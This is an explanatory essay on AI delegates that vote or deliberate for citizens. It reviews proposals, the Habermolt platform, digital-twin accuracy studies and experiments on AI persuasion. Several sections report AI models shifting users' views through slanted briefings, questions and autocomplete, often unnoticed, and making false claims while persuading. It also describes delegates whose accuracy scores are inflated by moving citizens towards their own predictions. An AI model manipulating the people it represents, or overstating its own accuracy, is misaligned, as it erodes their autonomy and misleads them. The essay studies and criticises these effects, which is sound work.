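# Feedback loops in proposals for AI delegates that vote or deliberate for citizens

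## AI delegates for citizens and the two-way loop

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes, ranks options or argues in a collective decision on behalf of one citizen. Proposals for such delegates have circulated since about 2018, and a few small systems now run. The proposals differ a lot in how much they let the delegate do. In some, it only predicts how the citizen would vote on a bill, while in others it casts the vote. All of them require the delegate to find out what the citizen thinks, and almost all also have it give the citizen information, which are two jobs that interfere with each other.

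Marta, an imaginary citizen, has never thought much about road charges when a bill is proposed that would let cities charge drivers for entering the centre at rush hour. Her AI delegate has a questionnaire from the day she signed up, her corrections of its earlier guesses, and perhaps a list of the newspapers she reads online. From these it predicts that she would vote yes. It sends her a half-page briefing on what the bill would do and how traffic changed in cities that tried the same thing, with a note at the bottom that it will vote yes unless she objects. She reads the briefing, finds it sensible and does nothing. The delegate votes yes and reports the vote to her, and she taps "agree". It stores the tap as evidence that its prediction was correct, and the next month it uses that evidence to predict her vote on parking fees.

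The delegate recorded its prediction as correct, but nobody knows what Marta would have said about road charges before the briefing arrived. If the delegate had predicted no and opened its briefing with the cost to people on night shifts, she might have tapped to confirm that prediction too.

The learning channel is everything that passes from citizen to delegate, including answers, corrections, votes and passive data such as reading habits. The informing channel is everything that passes from delegate to citizen, including briefings, questions, predictions, summaries and notices. Marta's baseline view is the view she would hold if the delegate had told her nothing. Fresh data are views that citizens newly state themselves, as opposed to the delegate's inferences or the citizens' silence. Marta's silence before the vote was not fresh data, and her tap afterwards is a weak example of it, because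 she only accepted a position the delegate had written for her.

### The shortage of attention

The usual argument for delegates starts from people's lack of time. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explains in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that representative democracy deals with this by bundling proposals into packages. Parties and candidates offer the packages, and voters pick one instead of judging each item, even if none fits them well. Augmented democracy aims to undo the bundling without requiring every citizen to read many bills. César Hidalgo proposed it in a 2018 TED talk. It relies on digital twins, each of which is a model of one person, built from their data, that predicts what they would say or choose. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of written answers from about a year after the talk, compares the twin to the profile that Netflix or Spotify keeps of each user to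 pick the next film or song. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for "voting avatars" that would debate and vote for each citizen, partly as a remedy for low turnout in electronic voting.

Hidalgo argues against simply letting people vote online themselves, because governments have tried this and few people take part. Decide Madrid let residents vote on how to spend public money, 30 million euros in the latest round when he wrote, but in a city of millions only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Senador Virtual, which shows Chileans the text of bills before their senate and asks simple questions about them, had run for more than a decade and drew a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that people's attention, rather than communication technology, limits direct democracy, and that turnout would fall further if governments asked people to vote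 more often.

Two cases of low turnout don't quite establish that. Chileans may have stayed away because they doubted that an online vote would change anything, in which case a delegate would add votes without adding much influence. That explanation is less convincing for Madrid, given the money at stake. The attention argument seems broadly plausible, but a citizen with no time to read bills also has no time to check a briefing about them. So the people with the most use for a delegate are presumably also the people who rely most on what it tells them.

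Voters already use general-purpose chatbots as an informal version of this arrangement. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it which Republicans he would not support and where he leans left. In October 2026, Yale researchers observed about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in the 35 US states with Senate races. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic news report on the research, says 36% asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. When users shared nothing, only Grok gave recommendations with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. The sample overstates how common the habit is, since a separate Pew survey that month found that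 8% of US adults had used chatbots for information on that year's elections. These chatbots are not delegates, because the voter still fills in the ballot, but the user and the chatbot can still influence each other. The Yale researchers noted that the questions a chatbot asks affect what users reveal, which in turn affects the advice they get later.

### How much authority the delegate gets

In Hidalgo's own design, the twin predicts how its user would vote on a bill before the national parliament, but the prediction isn't binding. Individual predictions stay private, while the system can publish totals so that people can compare a "congress of avatars" with the real one. Users supply active data (surveys, questionnaires, and above all corrections to wrong predictions) and, if they choose, passive data such as purchases, reading habits and social media activity. They can withdraw any of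 it at any time. They also choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, based on its accuracy and how much they trust its makers, and can switch whenever they like. Hidalgo thought at the time that neither people nor the technology were ready, and wanted toy systems so that people could practise and the technology could improve. But he also describes a dial that sets the share of decisions given to the twins, from one in a million to most of them.

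A non-binding twin can still influence its user. It shows her a predicted vote, possibly with an explanation of which data led to it, and prompts her to say whether the prediction is correct. It therefore informs her from the first day, even if no parliament ever looks at the result. A delegate's influence over its citizen can't be inferred from its formal powers.

The political economist Andrew Hall goes further in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from March 2026. Hall's delegates would monitor politics and suggest how to vote, or even serve as policymakers alongside human supervisors. They would also follow school board meetings and file comments on proposed regulations, which few citizens get round to doing. Hall lists ownership as one obstacle, because the company that runs the underlying model can alter the delegate's behaviour at any time and so influence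 what it tells its citizen.

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a proxy that asks its owner clarifying questions only when the owner's voting history and past conversations don't point clearly one way on a ballot question. It can also guess the owner's response to a new question and check the guess. If the guess is wrong, the proxy adjusts how often it consults the owner, and the owner learns how far to rely on it. Each owner sets the frequency, since people differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate. Schneier and Sanders call a proxy that votes "far more speculative" than one that advises. Beyond that, they imagine a legislature of millions of proxies, each of which consults its owner on the issues that person cares about most.

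The consult-when-unsure rule saves the owner's attention, but it depends heavily on the proxy being unsure when its guesses are likely to be wrong. A proxy that is confidently wrong about its owner won't consult them, so it won't get the answer that would correct it. Checking some of its confident guesses too would help, but it would interrupt the owner more often.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) would give AI delegates a lot of authority. It proposes a democracy in which citizens' agents vote on all legislation and each owner decides how much freedom the agent has. Online organisations have got closest to this in practice, probably because they can change their voting rules without amending a constitution. Event Horizon, a voting group that reports on the governance forum of the blockchain network Arbitrum, routed all its members' voting through AI agents. A member can still tell the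 agent how to vote, but the agent casts the vote. The group said it made the change partly because somebody had abused its voting pool, and agents gave the operators a way to intervene. This means a third party can stop votes by a member's delegate.

Some researchers reject AI delegates altogether. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens articulate their views and understand one another's, and opposes systems that speak on citizens' behalf. This approach would remove the delegate's vote but keep the informing channel, since a system that helps people put their views into words also influences the words they end up with.

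### Habermolt, a working platform

Most of these designs exist only on paper, but Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site in enough detail, including its prompts, to trace the loop through it. The site was small when the paper was written, having hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents, with 2,404 opinions.

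A user starts by talking to the agent. The agent is instructed to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time and behave like a good conversationalist, while learning the person's values in the background. When the user mentions something the agent judges meaningful, the agent writes it into a memory, a free-text document that it carries into every deliberation. Users who already run a personal agent with the OpenClaw software can connect that one instead.

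After the interview, the user doesn't need to be present. The agent checks the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, which the platform calls a heartbeat, and joins those where it judges that it remembers enough about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from that memory. Under its instructions, it must not hedge or give two-sided answers, and it must admit that it has no clear position if the memory gives no clear signal. Users need not know about most of the deliberations their agent has joined. They can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

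Each deliberation aims at one consensus statement. Any agent can read all the opinions and propose a candidate statement, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which counts, for each pair of statements, how many agents rank one above the other. A statement that beats every rival head to head wins. If there is no such statement because the majorities run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories and treats each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory. Deliberations have no rounds or deadline, so new candidates keep arriving after most agents have ranked. The platform inserts each new candidate in the middle of every existing ranking and recomputes the winner. Agents can then move the candidate up or down at a later heartbeat.

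In the last stage, revision, a user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement the agent wrote, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. Editing the memory affects all of the agent's later deliberations but not the opinions it has already submitted. To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions. A separate language model scores the actions the user has not yet reviewed for the risk of misrepresentation, and the email leads with the riskiest one and links to the editing page. Few users revise anything.

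That email has a weakness even when people read it, because the scoring model can compare each action only with the stored memory. If the agent misunderstood its user in the interview and then acts on that misunderstanding, the action matches the memory and should get a low risk score.

The interview can influence a citizen's views as well as record them. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a plainer account of the project from July 2026, gives the example of a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This is an illustration, not an experiment. The agent would store either answer as the parent's view and use it in later deliberations, with no record that the question had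 helped produce it.

### Predicting a citizen and changing one

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. For example, if depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, a delegate can have a self-fulfilling model of its citizen, one that becomes accurate because the citizen changes to resemble it.

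Suppose Marta's baseline view on road charges was no. If her delegate predicts yes, sends a bare notice of the vote and hears back a no, they can both see the error. The correction goes into the record, and the next prediction ought to improve. If the delegate predicts yes but sends a persuasive briefing and she replies yes, it has made the same mistake about her baseline view, but its prediction is scored as correct. She won't correct it, because she now sincerely agrees. If the delegate predicts no and then sends a briefing that changes her mind, its record shows an error, even though it predicted her baseline view correctly and may have served her well.

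So an accuracy score taken after the briefing mixes up how well the delegate knew Marta's view with how much it changed that view. Separating the two would require her baseline view, which nobody can observe once she has read the briefing. Existing formal definitions don't settle the matter. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker, 2025) defines digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the decision procedure yields an equivalent outcome. That target is clear when a person's views stay fixed, but for Marta it leaves open whether the delegate should match her views before or after the briefing.

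When a user edits an opinion on Habermolt, the platform cannot tell whether the agent had misread them or they have since changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's consensus statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. That would be easy and probably worth doing, although people do not always know why they hold their current views. It would also miss users who were moved towards their agent's position, because they have no edit to make.

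Schneier and Sanders, who support AI delegates, worry that citizens may come to believe the AI's version of their preferences, and warn of "the same sort of feedback loops that propel people towards extreme views". They offer no data for this, and a delegate could equally make its own predictions come true by pulling its citizen towards bland, average views. It could also strengthen a view the citizen already holds, which would make the citizen easier to predict. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

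The harder complication is that a citizen may have no real baseline view. Marta, for example, had never thought about road charges. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a case of this from a Stanford class on AI and governance, in which thirty students each trained an agent to vote for them on shareholder proposals. One student let the agent choose all the questions, stopped it after ten, and asked how it would vote on things he had not yet answered. The agent replied with a general principle, that he did not want to restrict companies and only wanted transparency. He had never put it that way himself, but he thought it was exactly right. His agreement doesn't show whether the agent found something he already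 believed or gave him a tidy formula that he was happy to adopt.

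## What the delegate learns from citizens and how accurately

To vote on a bill for someone, a delegate needs a description of that person and a way to predict their vote from it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who own shares through mutual funds and leave the voting to fund managers. The system takes information x_i about shareholder i and a proposal p_k, and returns P(yes | x_i, p_k), the probability that the shareholder would approve the proposal. The fund can round each probability to a yes or no vote, or add up the unrounded probabilities, weighted by each person's stake. A political version would give everyone the same weight.

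The description can contain almost anything that passes through the learning channel. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking people for their background and policy views when they join and again from time to time, with open questions so that they can give their reasons. Passive data require no questions. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested models such as GPT-4o on posts from Reddit and an online debating site. Knowing which side a citizen is on is of limited use to a delegate, though. It could vote the party line for her, but that would bring back the bundling that augmented democracy aims to undo.

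A developer can feed the description to a language model in two ways. With prompting, all citizens share one model, which receives a citizen's description before the question. Marta's delegate and her neighbour's differ only in that text. With fine-tuning, the developer changes the model's parameters by training it further on real people's choices. In the studies below, developers usually train a shared model on many people's choices rather than a separate model for each citizen, so the model learns how descriptions relate to choices. Fine-tuning tends to improve accuracy, but a model trained only on environmental proposals may do worse on executive pay.

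No citizen will have answered every question in advance, so the model has to fill gaps. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then had a model predict each person's answers to survey questions. Sometimes the model retrieved an answer the person had given in passing. At other times it inferred one, for example that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied on broad facts about the person and general patterns it had learned. If Marta had mentioned that she drives to work, the model could infer her view on road charges from that, but not very reliably.

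### The Brazilian experiment

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of augmented democracy using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models it tested are now several generations old, so its accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reprints the study as its first chapter.

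The data came from Brazucracia, a website that showed volunteers two policies at a time from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, and reported their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The researchers randomly split the participants in half and turned each choice made by the first half into a short text, for instance that a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio preferred action against tax evasion to privatising state companies. They fine-tuned six language models on these texts, giving each pair in both orders because models tend to favour the option in one position. The models then predicted the other half's choices.

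The best of them, LLaMA-2, got 76.7% of the choices right, and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 70.4%. A coin flip would get 50%. The models had seen only a demographic description of each person and none of the person's own choices, so these scores measure how well a model can guess a stranger's priorities from a few facts. A delegate that also used its citizen's own choices would be harder to build, but probably more accurate.

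Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models were also right 65–77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule doesn't apply. They had clearly learned something besides party, but some of it may be which proposals nearly everyone likes, since a model can learn that from training on half the participants. A rule that always picks the more popular proposal would be a tougher benchmark than the bundle rule.

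Adding a model's predictions improved estimates of the group's preferences more when the sample was small. The researchers scored each proposal by the share of its pairings it won, then measured how closely the scores from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, matched those from all 267. The squared correlation was about 30%. It rose to about 75% when they added the model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The predictions are therefore useful for estimating what a group wants, but an accurate total is weak evidence that each delegate would vote correctly, because errors about individuals can cancel out.

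All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated participants better than the rest. The sample contained more liberals, but the gap remained when the researchers retrained the models on balanced groups. If delegates made the same pattern of errors, they would be more likely to vote wrongly for a conservative without a degree than for a liberal with one.

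### Twins built from people's own answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave their digital twins far more information. Each participant had answered over 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and GPT-4.1 read all of those answers before responding as that person. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, in which people and their twins answered the same questions separately. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

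| What the model read about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation between their predictions and people's real answers. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two similar people would answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics predict 3 for both, and twins built from all the data predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the second pair is in the right order. Knowing the order would help a campaign decide whom to contact first. It helps a delegate less, because a vote depends on whether the person supports or opposes the proposal. A delegate could correctly predict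 that Marta likes road charges more than her neighbour does and still get her vote wrong. The correlations were lower still on political questions.

Park and colleagues report more favourable results. In the current version of their work, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, they measured how often a twin picked exactly the same answer as its person on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. They withheld the answers to the tested questions and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Demographic twins got 60.4% right, hardly better than giving everyone the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Twins with the interview got 69.4%, and twins with both the interview and other survey answers got 72.8%. A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later,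 they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

An older figure of 85% from this project still circulates. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is agreement divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers, not a raw rate of agreement. Dividing this way raises every score. On the same measure, the combined twins now score about 92%, but giving every person the most common answer scores 75%. It seems fairer to say that the twins cover about two-thirds of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

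The large difference between the two projects' results probably has more to do with how closely the personal data matched the questions than with the quality of the model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no improvement. The data given to their twins came mostly from personality and reasoning tests, while the questions were about things like hiring algorithms and sharing news articles. An ordinary statistical model did little better with the same data, even after training on 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, with a correlation below 0.29. The interviews in the other project covered people's lives and their views on society, which is much of what the General Social Survey asks about. If this is right, a delegate should do well on issues close to those its citizen has talked about and much worse on an unfamiliar bill, where the citizen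 would probably most want help.

More data can also fail to improve predictions, or make them worse. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a survey firm's report on its own tests, found that its most detailed twins were better at predicting respondents' votes in the 2026 midterms but worse at predicting their approval of Trump. In five economic games with real money, Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys didn't reduce the twins' error at all. They suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake. Voting is partly an expression of values and partly an act with something at stake.

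Citizens may not need to spend long being interviewed. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That doesn't quite show that a 24-minute interview would be enough, since the remaining fragments came from a conversation that had covered everything. Richer data also seem to make accuracy more equal across groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. With interviews and surveys combined, the gaps by education and income shrank to under three percentage points, no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups answered the same questions two weeks apart. Citizens who never give an interview would get a delegate based on their demographics, with larger gaps in accuracy between groups.

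Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to argue on people's behalf. In their data, groups of three to five people in the UK gave opinions on a political question, read a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator, and wrote critiques that the mediator used to revise it. The researchers trained models to write these critiques and tested them on 462 people who were not in the training data. Because they define representation by the group's outcome, they also replaced human critiques with artificial ones and compared the revised statements. The fine-tuned models clearly beat the untuned ones when they replaced every critique in a group. When only one critique was replaced, even the weakest model did fairly well, which the researchers attributed to the mediator's tendency to disregard outlying critiques.

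If the mediator ignores a lone dissenter, a delegate can misstate that person's view and still pass the outcome test, because the outcome doesn't change. Jarrett and colleagues also used AI models to judge the results, and they say future work needs people to check their own delegates.

### What fills the gaps on Habermolt

On Habermolt, agents write opinions about topics their users may never have discussed. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each deliberation were, using cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike, with a mean similarity of 0.745, than the 33 that followed an interview on the topic, which scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is", although almost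 all of those agents had a memory of their user that met the researchers' threshold for "substantial", which was only 200 characters, or two or three sentences.

These numbers fit a simple explanation. Agents whose memories contain little about a topic fall back on what the underlying model would say by default, so their opinions are alike. An interview gives each agent something specific to use, and the opinions spread out. The 107 opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), which suggests that different models share similar defaults. Agents with longer profiles wrote slightly more typical opinions, not more distinctive ones as one would expect (the correlation between profile length and similarity was +0.15).

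But this is far from proof. Early users of a site like this may really agree about AI governance, in which case similar opinions would be accurate. The interviewed users may have had stronger or more unusual views on the topic to begin with, and there were only 33 opinions from them. Cosine similarity also reflects wording, so part of the drop might come from agents borrowing their users' phrases. A long profile can contain nothing about the topic, and Low and colleagues note that users with long profiles may be a narrower group. A cleaner test would have the agent write an opinion from memory, interview the same user on the same topic, write a second opinion, and let the user judge both.

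Studies that compare twins directly with the underlying model support the explanation that the model's default answers fill gaps in the data about a person. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the model's answers without personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real people's answers (0.252). Park and colleagues found the same pattern in twins built from demographic data, which agreed with the generic answer 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys showed the reverse, agreeing with the generic answer 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time. This suggests that good data about the person can largely displace the defaults.

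The defaults have political content. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked four models for their own votes on contested policies, and the answers leaned liberal. They then had the models vote for a set of invented Americans. When a model predicted how each person would vote, the result matched its own default 57–65% of the time, depending on the model. When it judged what would serve the person's long-term interests, the match rose to 72–83%, and average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check which votes were correct. The findings are still a warning for proposals to have delegates vote as citizens would if they had time to study the issue, because there is no recorded answer to check such a vote against, and the model's own politics can easily replace the citizen's.

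### Testing on past answers and testing in use

The accuracy tests on real people compare predictions with answers that people gave without seeing the predictions. The Brazilian volunteers, for example, never interacted with the models that predicted their choices. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can reproduce someone's views, but it leaves out the informing channel, so a delegate that pulls its citizen strongly towards its own predictions would get the same score as one that has no effect on her.

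Park and colleagues' study comes closest to an exception, because an AI interviewed participants for two hours before they took the survey. The AI's questions could have shifted some of their answers, but comparing the two rounds of the survey can't reveal any shift because both came after the interview.

Some studies test how twins change their minds. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) borrows the method of deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after they read balanced information. Human partisans became less hostile to the other party, while GPT-5.1 playing partisans became more hostile. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) built twins of 341 participants in an earlier study and found that the twins gave way to other people's opinions more easily than the participants had. A delegate that deliberates while its citizen is away could therefore start with her exact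 views and still change them in ways she would not. Neither study tests how a real person reacts to her delegate, which a feedback loop depends on.

Testing a delegate already in use would take a few extra steps. Before the delegate mentions a bill to anyone, it records its prediction for each citizen where nobody can alter it, and the citizens state their own views. The delegate then briefs some of them and says nothing to a randomly chosen holdout group. Afterwards everyone answers again. Suppose the predictions match 65% of the first answers in both groups, and that on the second answers the match stays at 65% in the holdout group but rises to 80% among the briefed citizens. The usual test would give an accuracy of 65%, while a delegate that scored itself after its briefings would report 80%. The 15-point difference comes from briefed citizens moving towards the prediction.

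The holdout group is necessary because people change their answers anyway. About a fifth of the survey answers in Park and colleagues' study were different two weeks later, so a before-and-after comparison would show many changes even if the briefings had no effect. A test on one bill would also show only one round of influence. Detecting the feedback loop would require several bills, with the delegate learning from the answers it had helped to change and using them for its next predictions.

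## How briefings, questions and advice change citizens' views

Nobody appears to have run the holdout test on a personal delegate in use. The best evidence on how a delegate's messages might change citizens' views comes from chatbots that researchers told to persuade people, writing tools with slanted suggestions, and the voting advice that AI already gives. Each resembles part of the informing channel, in which a delegate decides which bills to raise with Marta, asks her questions about them, sends her briefings and recommends a vote. It could influence her at any of these steps.

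### Choosing issues and asking questions

Marta had no view on road charges until her delegate brought them up. A delegate that follows hundreds of bills has to leave most of them out, and Marta will form opinions mainly about the ones it mentions. The Dutch website Keus.nl shows how badly an AI can choose topics. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, it asked voters AI-generated questions and suggested local parties. Voters consulted it 70,000 times, according to *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij*, an item on the Dutch opinion site Joop. It asked about managing the dunes in Gouda, which is well inland, and could also match people with a Gouda party that doesn't exist. Its maker eventually shut it down.

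Someone who lives in Gouda would probably notice a question about dunes, but would be much less likely to notice that the site had left out an issue they cared about, even though that omission could change their result just as much.

The wording of a question matters too. In Low and Duys's example, the parent supports or opposes banning social media for under-15s depending on what the agent asks. Low and Duys add that the agent decides which answers to write into its memory and how to interpret vague ones, so a balanced list of questions wouldn't solve the whole problem.

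A delegate has good reason to explain its questions, because people who don't understand them may answer at random and give it poor data. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, says in *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) that this happens with Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that compares voters with parties. Users click at random on statements they don't understand. Zhu's team found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot that explains the terms, and to feel better informed afterwards. But an explanation can tilt the answer. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot whose explanations come from qualified researchers rather than a language model. Its answers are limited, but outsiders can check a fixed set of texts for slant.

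Research on writing assistants suggests that people can change their minds while putting their views into words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on the now very old GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. Many had not noticed that the assistant was slanted.

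Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) extended this to other social issues in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of it. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text had less effect than writing with them. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce the shift.

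This is fairly close to what happens when a delegate helps a citizen state her position. If the delegate suggests the phrase "fair charges for road use" and Marta adopts it, she may come to favour the bill more while believing that she has simply explained what she thinks. The comparison is limited because the assistants were deliberately slanted and the surveys came right after the writing. A delegate's suggestions might be less slanted, but it would make them for years.

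### What persuasive chatbots can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position, and those who had initially disagreed 15.2 points.

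Marta's delegate sends her half a page to read, so a side test in the same study is closer to her case. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading its message. That puts the effect of the message alone at about 7 points, so a one-sided briefing can apparently have most of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

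Effects on the choice between well-known candidates are smaller. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American one, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*, puts the resulting shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, it gives a realistic estimate of under one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choice. In a similar experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

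The most likely reason for this difference is that most Americans had a party loyalty and a long-held opinion of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, delegates could influence people a lot, because most of the bills they handle will be more like the psychedelics measure. A delegate's predictions are also likely to be worst on unfamiliar bills, so its briefings could change Marta's views most on the issues where it knows least about what she thought beforehand.

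### Why the models were persuasive, and how accurate they were

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies in the 2025 experiments, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 under a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more people. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts directly in Canada by telling some of the models to avoid them. A conversation in favour of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 points without them.

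*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a further set of experiments, which compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. In text conversations, the AI models shifted people's views by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters.

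Speed and volume seem to account for most of that lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. It's still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

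Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why it was more persuasive when told to focus on facts, because another model that was told to make things up produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that models run out of accurate facts when they produce a large number of claims.

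Listeners provide little check on false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the other side had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy can also differ by political side. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the truth. So delegates that argue from their citizens' side might give conservatives less reliable briefings than they give liberals.

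A developer could also make a delegate more persuasive without meaning to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times more computing power. The newer version's claims were also less accurate. The two versions were about the same size and differed in their later training. If an ordinary update can change persuasiveness this much, a measurement of a delegate's influence may be out of date within a year.

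All these models had instructions to persuade people, which a well-designed delegate would not have. The results are therefore better evidence of what a one-sided briefing can do than of what a balanced one would do. But a delegate could produce a one-sided briefing without saying anything false or trying to persuade. It could give eight claims for the bill and two against because those were the claims it found.

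### Getting people to act

Marta's delegate learns from her taps, so what she does matters as well as what she thinks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat.

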